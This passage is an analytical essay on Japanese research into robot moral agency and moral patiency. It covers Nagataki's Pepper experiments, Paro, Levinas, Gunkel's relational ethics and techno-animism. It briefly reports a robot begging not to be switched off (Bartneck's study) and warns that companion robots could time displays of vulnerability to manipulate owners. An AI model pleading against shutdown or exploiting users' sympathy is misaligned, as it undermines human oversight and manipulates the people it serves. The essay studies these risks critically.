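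The groups were probably also too small to show that people judge robots and humans alike. The forty students were split into four groups of about ten, and a study of that size can easily miss a fairly large difference. The students were also all men from one Japanese university, and attitudes to robots may vary between countries. Hashimoto and colleagues cite Malle and colleagues, who reported in 2015 that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots, and Komatsu, who reported in 2016 that Japanese students apply the same norms to both. The students who turned handles with Pepper may therefore have already judged robots and humans alike before the experiment. The team would have to repeat it in another country to find out.

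In the project's final report, Miura, Nagataki and colleagues claim "a certain degree of affirmative answer" to their thesis that a robot with a personality is a moral agent. But answers about blame only show what people think of the robot. Nagataki holds that a moral agent needs an inner world of its own, so on his view everyone in the experiment could blame Pepper and be mistaken. This problem matters less for Shibata, who holds that whether a being has an inner world depends partly on how others regard it.

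### Stories, conversation and imitation

Because the pandemic prevented face-to-face experiments for much of 2020, Nagataki and colleagues used online questionnaires based on short scenarios. They found that people who readily credit robots with an inner life tended to feel uncomfortable about robots' moral judgements. This casts some doubt on the hope that an inner world would make robots more welcome in society. It is easier to reconcile with the claim that an inner world makes a robot a moral agent, because a decision about who should die may well be more disturbing if somebody made it. Another possible explanation is that some people find robots unsettling in general and imagine minds in them for that reason. Nagataki and colleagues acknowledge that the online study did not produce all the results they had expected.

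The following year, Nagataki and colleagues wrote stories based on their three conditions (a similar body, irreplaceability and consideration for fragility) and tested them online. In all four stories, people judged a robot's conduct in a moral dilemma just as they judged a human's, and which story they read made no difference. The team counts this as progress, and it is encouraging for anyone who wants people to hold robots to human standards. But the result doesn't support the three conditions, because if people used them to decide who is a moral agent, a story that stressed one of them should have changed their judgments. Perhaps the stories conveyed the conditions too weakly to have an effect, or perhaps people judge the choice itself and pay little attention to who made it.

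The null result also weakens the case for bodily synchrony, which may not be needed to explain why people blamed Pepper. The participants read stories and did not move in time with a robot as part of the study, but they still judged the robot as they would a human.

In another experiment that year, the team found that people saw a robot as more human-like when its dialogue encouraged them to blend concepts, or combine separate ideas into a new one. The dialogue also stimulated creative thinking. Nagataki and colleagues connect this to morality because they think that a robot cannot be a moral agent while it is a mere tool, and that people and robots must be able to create things together. But a robot can be a stimulating conversation partner without being answerable for anything, so the experiment is more relevant to companionship than to responsibility.

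Movement can also make a machine seem human. In an experiment from the 2019 report, Nagataki and colleagues studied how synchrony and turn-taking affect whether a partner seems human. They compared people who interacted with another person and people who interacted with a machine. When the machine had learned to simulate human patterns of movement, people found it quite hard to tell it from a person. This fits Nagataki's view that we perceive others through their bodies. It also makes the impression a poor guide to whether a partner has a mind, because the machine produced it with a learned pattern.

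Nagataki and colleagues planned to use parts of their stories in experiments where people meet a robot face to face. These experiments could include the comparison missing from the results with Pepper. Everyone would be given the same robot, which would adapt to some people and move at random with others, while a third group would judge it without touching a handle.

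## What do people owe to robots, and how do robots change people?

In the second half of their 2018 paper, Liberati and Nagataki argue that a society that builds vulnerable robots also changes its members, because people become who they are partly through the others they meet. Their argument relies on the French philosophers Emmanuel Levinas and Jean-Paul Sartre.

### Need and the gaze

Husserl held that I recognize another person through empathy, starting from a body I perceive in the world. Levinas and Sartre objected that this makes the other person too much like a thing I am looking at.

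Levinas holds that when I meet someone who needs help, their need makes a claim on me whether I like it or not. He uses the "face" of the other to mean the other's exposure to harm rather than a set of features. Responding to the other's need is part of what makes me a subject, not an activity I take up once I am already a complete person.

Sartre starts with another person looking at me. Their look makes me an object in their world, and I feel shame or pride because I see myself as they see me. I cannot control what they make of me, so in Sartre's account I am the vulnerable one, whereas in Levinas's it is the other person.

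Liberati and Nagataki apply Levinas's idea to the Sociable Trash Robot, developed in Toyohashi, Japan. The robot is meant to collect litter but cannot pick anything up by itself, so people nearby have to help. Someone who had ignored the litter may see it as something to clear away once the robot needs help with it. Liberati and Nagataki conclude that the robot changes people's values as well as their behaviour. Michio Okada, one of the researchers behind the robot, gives everyday examples in the Japanese journal アド・スタディーズ (2022). When he sees a cleaning robot stuck in a corner or a serving robot hesitating in a restaurant, he wants to help. He moves a chair out of the way and feels a little happier, as if he and the machine were tidying the room together.

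These cases show that people will help a helpless machine, but not that the machine changes their values. Liberati and Nagataki give no evidence that the helpers still picked up litter once the robot had gone. People don't always respond kindly, either. In his talk *日本人とロボット* (The Japanese and robots), Makoto Kureha (2022), a philosopher at Yamaguchi University, cites a study of robot abuse by Nomura and colleagues. The abusers saw the robots as human-like but still mistreated them out of curiosity, for fun or because others told them to.

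Liberati and Nagataki concede that neither Levinas nor Sartre tied the Other to a physical body. They take Levinas's face to be the same in a human and a robot, and Sartre's gaze to require only that others might be present. This is awkward for a paper about design, because if the body makes no difference, it hardly matters how engineers build a robot's body. They answer that the call for help may be general, but the right response depends on the body, since a person needs bread and a robot needs electricity. Similarly, anyone's gaze can expose a person, but what it exposes depends on the observer's senses.

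Their answer explains why bodies matter once a robot counts as an other, but not why a robot should count as one. Even if Levinas requires no particular kind of body, it doesn't follow that anything with needs can make an ethical demand. A phone with a flat battery needs electricity, but its owner does it no wrong by leaving it in a drawer. The vulnerability that Liberati and Nagataki required of a moral agent included pain, illness and death, whereas the trash robot is vulnerable only in that it visibly can't do its job alone.

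Their example for Sartre is a robot with a thermal infrared camera, which could detect from the heat of someone's skin that they are sexually aroused. People can usually hide this from everyone else in the room, so the robot would expose them in a new way. But a sensor that switches on a corridor light also detects body heat, and people don't feel ashamed in front of it. To feel the shame Sartre describes, I have to think that someone is looking at me. Perhaps a robot with eyes gives that impression, or perhaps I am thinking of the people who could see the recording. The recording could expose me to them even if the robot had no mind, and it could wrongly suggest arousal, because skin also warms for other reasons.

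Some evidence suggests that a robot's gaze affects people. In *Meeting the Gaze of the Robot*, Ferro (2022) reports an experiment by Schellen and colleagues in which people who had behaved deceptively tended to be more honest after a humanoid robot made eye contact with them. She also cites Kelley and colleagues, who found that a robot's gaze did not engage a brain region involved in human eye contact. A robot's gaze can therefore influence conduct without working as a human gaze does, and greater honesty need not come from shame. Ferro interprets Liberati and Nagataki as saying that a robot that detects my emotions and makes me feel vulnerable might bring us closer. Liberati and Nagataki claim only that such a robot changes how exposed I am, which could just as well make me keep my distance.

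### Paro and care

The people who blamed Pepper treated the robot as a moral agent, while a care-home resident who strokes Paro, the robotic therapy seal, when it cries is treating it as a moral patient. Liberati and Nagataki write only that people treat Paro as if it were a moral subject.

Paro receives this treatment even though it doesn't speak or look human and has only soft fur and a weak cry. Liberati and Nagataki attribute its effect to touch, which they say can provoke a kind of moral sympathy for the partner. This fits the importance of touch in Nagataki's account of perception. It also shows a limit of that account, because touch can make a resident feel sympathy whether or not there is anyone to sympathize with.

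The words "as if" leave open whether people owe Paro anything, and Liberati and Nagataki never say that they do. If Paro feels nothing, a resident who throws it across the room may upset the others, but does not wrong Paro. Some virtue ethicists would still object. According to Inohara, Cappuccio and colleagues hold that mistreating social robots is bad for the person who does it, because repeated cruelty forms a cruel character. This view would fit Liberati and Nagataki's interest in how robots shape people, though they do not propose it.

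Nagataki seems to have written little else about care robots. NII lists vulnerability among his research keywords and clinical nursing among the fields of projects he joined, and his study of occupational therapists examined how people read patients. Others have applied the phenomenology of the body to care more extensively. In *Vulnerable Bodies in Human–Robot Interactions*, Parviainen and Pirhonen treat robot care for older people as a bodily practice involving caregivers, care receivers and robots. This account is closer to life in a care home than one limited to a single person and a single robot.

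Japan has spent heavily on such machines. 恋水 and 加藤 (2017), in *介護ロボットのELSIを巡る日本の現状とその背景に関する考察*, explain that the government wanted to relieve a shortage of care workers and create a new industry. From 2013 it funded developers and helped them find care homes for trials, mainly of robots that assist with daily activities or with carers' work. In 2016 its medical research agency also began evaluating communication robots. Suma Ikeuchi (2023), in *高齢化のなかケアの枯渇とどう向き合うか*, found that many people involved supported automation, but some questioned its purpose and effects. She argues that policymakers treat care as a resource to count and trade, and overlook that people do it with their feelings and bodies. In the fiscal year that ended in March 2025, a Kyoto University law professor was leading a project on the ethical, legal and social issues of intimate relationships with "cohabiting robots", as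 稲谷 (2024) reports in *「共棲ロボット」との親密な関係形成におけるELSIに関する越境型文理融合研究*.

### Relational views and the third party

Many people would say that whether we owe Paro anything depends on whether it can feel. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh calls this the properties approach. We choose a property that matters morally, such as the capacity to suffer, and check whether the robot has it.

In *The Rights of Machines*, David Gunkel sees several difficulties with basing moral standing on a property such as consciousness or the capacity to feel pain. Philosophers disagree about which property matters and about what words like "consciousness" and "pain" mean. Even if they agreed, nobody could observe another being's pain directly. Dental students train on a robot called Simroid that cries out when they "hurt" it, but they cannot know from the cry alone whether it feels anything. An engineer might try to settle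 the matter by building a robot that really suffers, but doing so would be ethically dubious.

Coeckelbergh proposes to start from relationships instead. On this relational view, people give a robot moral standing through how they live and interact with it, without first having to establish what goes on inside it. Gunkel describes ethics on this view as a matter of "decision and not discovery". He cites an experiment in which Bartneck and colleagues asked people to switch off a robot and wipe its memory while it begged them not to. People hesitated considerably, even though the robot was no more sophisticated than a basic chatbot.

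Gunkel regards such experiments as confirming the relational view. But they show how people react to a robot, and those people could still be wrong about what they owe it. The same limit applies to *Preliminary Investigation of Moral Expansiveness for Robots* (2019), an experiment with 25 students in Japan. The students interacted with a robot and then learned of its disposal. Those who expected more rapport with the robot extended more moral concern to it, but a general liking for robots might explain both.

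Nagataki accepts part of the relational view. He and Liberati agree that meeting a robot can change people before anyone has settled what the robot is. But they look for properties that would make it a moral agent, including a similar body and an inner world. Naomi Nemura (2023) goes much further in *ロボット倫理はどこに向かうのか* (Where is robot ethics heading?). She argues that moral agents and moral patients both arise from interactions among all entities, living or not, rather than from some underlying substance.

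Another of Gunkel's objections applies to Nagataki's condition of similarity. Gunkel thinks that people who extend moral standing by looking for what others share with humans end up ignoring what makes them different. Nagataki can reply that he requires otherness too, but he counts a robot's difference in its favour only once the robot is like us.

Gunkel uses Levinas to avoid this problem, since Levinas asks us to respond to another before we know what it is. In his 2023 talk *関係に基づいた非-人間的なものへの道徳的地位の付与とその難点*, Tatsuya Tachibana doubts that this works for robots. He points out that for Levinas, recognizing another person means recognizing a hunger. Hunger requires a vulnerable body that needs food to stay alive, and having such a body is a property. Levinas's ethics might extend to animals, but robots raise a further problem because they exist only if people make them. Building a robot that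 could go hungry might add another suffering being to the world.

As a solution, Tachibana tentatively suggests that hunger may matter because the other could die but has not died yet, rather than because hunger hurts. He imagines a robot that feels pain but cannot be destroyed, and asks whether its pain would give it moral standing. It surely would, which suggests that mortality cannot replace pain in every case.

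His other objection is that Gunkel discusses only the meeting between a person and a robot, and leaves out other people. Suppose an owner comes to care about a pet robot. If the robot is to have rights in society, strangers must respect them too, and the owner also has duties to those strangers. When the robot and a stranger both need protection, the owner has to compare their claims. Levinas calls this the problem of justice, and brings in a "third party" to address it. Gunkel faces a harder problem than Levinas, because he leaves open what the robot is, while Levinas could assume that everyone involved was human.

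Gunkel answers the charge of relativism by saying that people have to set moral standards together and keep renewing them. This would bring in the third party, but people who set standards together have to give one another reasons. If they must choose between saving a robot and a stranger, someone will certainly ask whether the robot can suffer. Inohara finds a similar gap in the relational view, which offers no way to decide whose experience should count when some people treat a being as one of us and others refuse.

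Tachibana does not discuss Liberati and Nagataki, but his objections bear on their work too. His point about hunger supports their interest in vulnerable bodies but counts against their comparison of bread with electricity. They also leave out the third party. In a care home, a nurse may have to choose between recharging Paro for one resident and helping another out of bed. The nurse has to weigh the two residents' needs, but has no reason to treat Paro's flat battery as a need of Paro's own.

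### Can a vulnerable robot manipulate people?

Liberati and Nagataki write that society shapes itself by designing robots' vulnerability. Companies with products to sell do much of this designing. Kureha repeats a warning from Boden and colleagues that a manufacturer could invoke a robot's needs or desires to make the owner buy unnecessary things. The infrared camera makes this more worrying, because a robot that could detect its owner's feelings could also time its cry for when the owner would find it hardest to resist.

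Kureha does not think the dangers are proven. When asked directly, many people deny that robots have minds, so it is unclear that they are deceived, and he finds too little evidence of serious psychological harm. But people can know that a robot has no mind and still find it hard to ignore, as Bartneck's participants did. People with dementia may not even know this. Bioethics Today's *Heartstrings and Hardware* describes the risk that they become confused about the status of LOVOT, a companion robot, and grow attached to its predictable and unconditional responses. It is also unclear whether the developer, the care home or its staff would be responsible for the emotional effects.

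Concern for such users can become condescending. In *ロボットユーザーへのステレオタイプ・偏見の問題*, Kureha (2024) criticizes the stereotype that people who use robots are lonely, which he finds especially in writing on robotics and robot ethics. He links it to existing stereotypes about older people. A resident may simply enjoy Paro's company, as others enjoy a television series.

One reply to the charge of manipulation is that vulnerability on both sides improves a relationship. *Designing Mutually Vulnerable Human-Robot Interaction* (Daus 2021) defines mutual vulnerability as being open to the same risk. Sailors in a storm trust one another not to sink the boat, because anyone who sank it would drown too. Such trust also gives people a freedom that Daus calls relational autonomy. For example, two colleagues who both need a project to succeed can forgive each other a missed deadline. Daus cites experiments in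 which people trusted a robot more when it expressed vulnerability, and others in which members of a team also came to trust one another more.

This reply works much better for people than for present-day robots. Daus himself argues that a robot's expression of vulnerability is not enough for relational autonomy. The robot would also have to perceive what the person stands to lose and allow them more freedom accordingly, which he considers unrealistic for now. Present-day robots also have nothing of their own to lose if a friendship fails. Their expressions of vulnerability would then only increase trust, which a manufacturer that wanted to exploit its customers would welcome. Daus recommends that people who receive a companion robot also get a social worker, so that they have someone with whom they can share a real risk.

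In *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues want designers of care robots to follow the principles of autonomy and vulnerability. By that standard, the trash robot looks fairly harmless. It really can't pick up the litter, anyone can see why it needs help, and people can walk away. A companion robot that cries whenever its owner puts it down would be harder to defend, especially if the owner can't tell that the distress is only programmed.

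### Is there a special Japanese bond with robots?

A popular explanation for Japanese interest in robots is "techno-animism", the idea that Shinto or Buddhist traditions lead the Japanese to see souls in machines and befriend them easily. Some supporters think this gives Japan an advantage in building a society shared with robots. Kureha rejects techno-animism, and his criticism also concerns Gunkel's suggestion that treating robots as mere tools seems right from a Western point of view but not from a Japanese one.

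Kureha accepts some evidence of animist beliefs in Japan. In surveys, Japanese respondents were more likely than British, Irish or American ones to say that things can have a soul or spirit. But this does not make them fonder of robots. Bartneck and colleagues compared seven countries and found that Americans had the most positive attitudes towards robots. Haring and colleagues found Japanese and European students about equally positive. Sensing life in moving objects is also a general human tendency.

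He is equally sceptical of the historical explanation, which relies on the claim that the Japanese have always lived in harmony with nature. Historians instead describe centuries of heavy intervention in the landscape. Japan's forests recovered from severe logging because people restricted felling and planted trees, not because they loved nature. Kureha also worries that praise for a supposedly Japanese attitude to robots can hide problems such as gender stereotypes in the robots' design.

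His criticism does not apply to the 2018 argument, because Liberati and Nagataki do not appeal to a Japanese tradition. They draw on Levinas, Sartre, Habermas and Merleau-Ponty, and their Japanese examples are robots and research in robotics. In *ロボット・宗教・ジェンダー* (Robots, religion and gender), Tomoji Odori (2022) interprets a different robot in religious terms. Since 2019, a temple in Kyoto has had an android in the form of Kannon that preaches on the Heart Sutra. Odori suggests that the Buddhist belief that even plants and the land attain Buddhahood leads people to see a Buddha-nature in the android too. Nagataki takes his claim that people and things are made of the same stuff from Merleau-Ponty, although it may sound similar to this belief.
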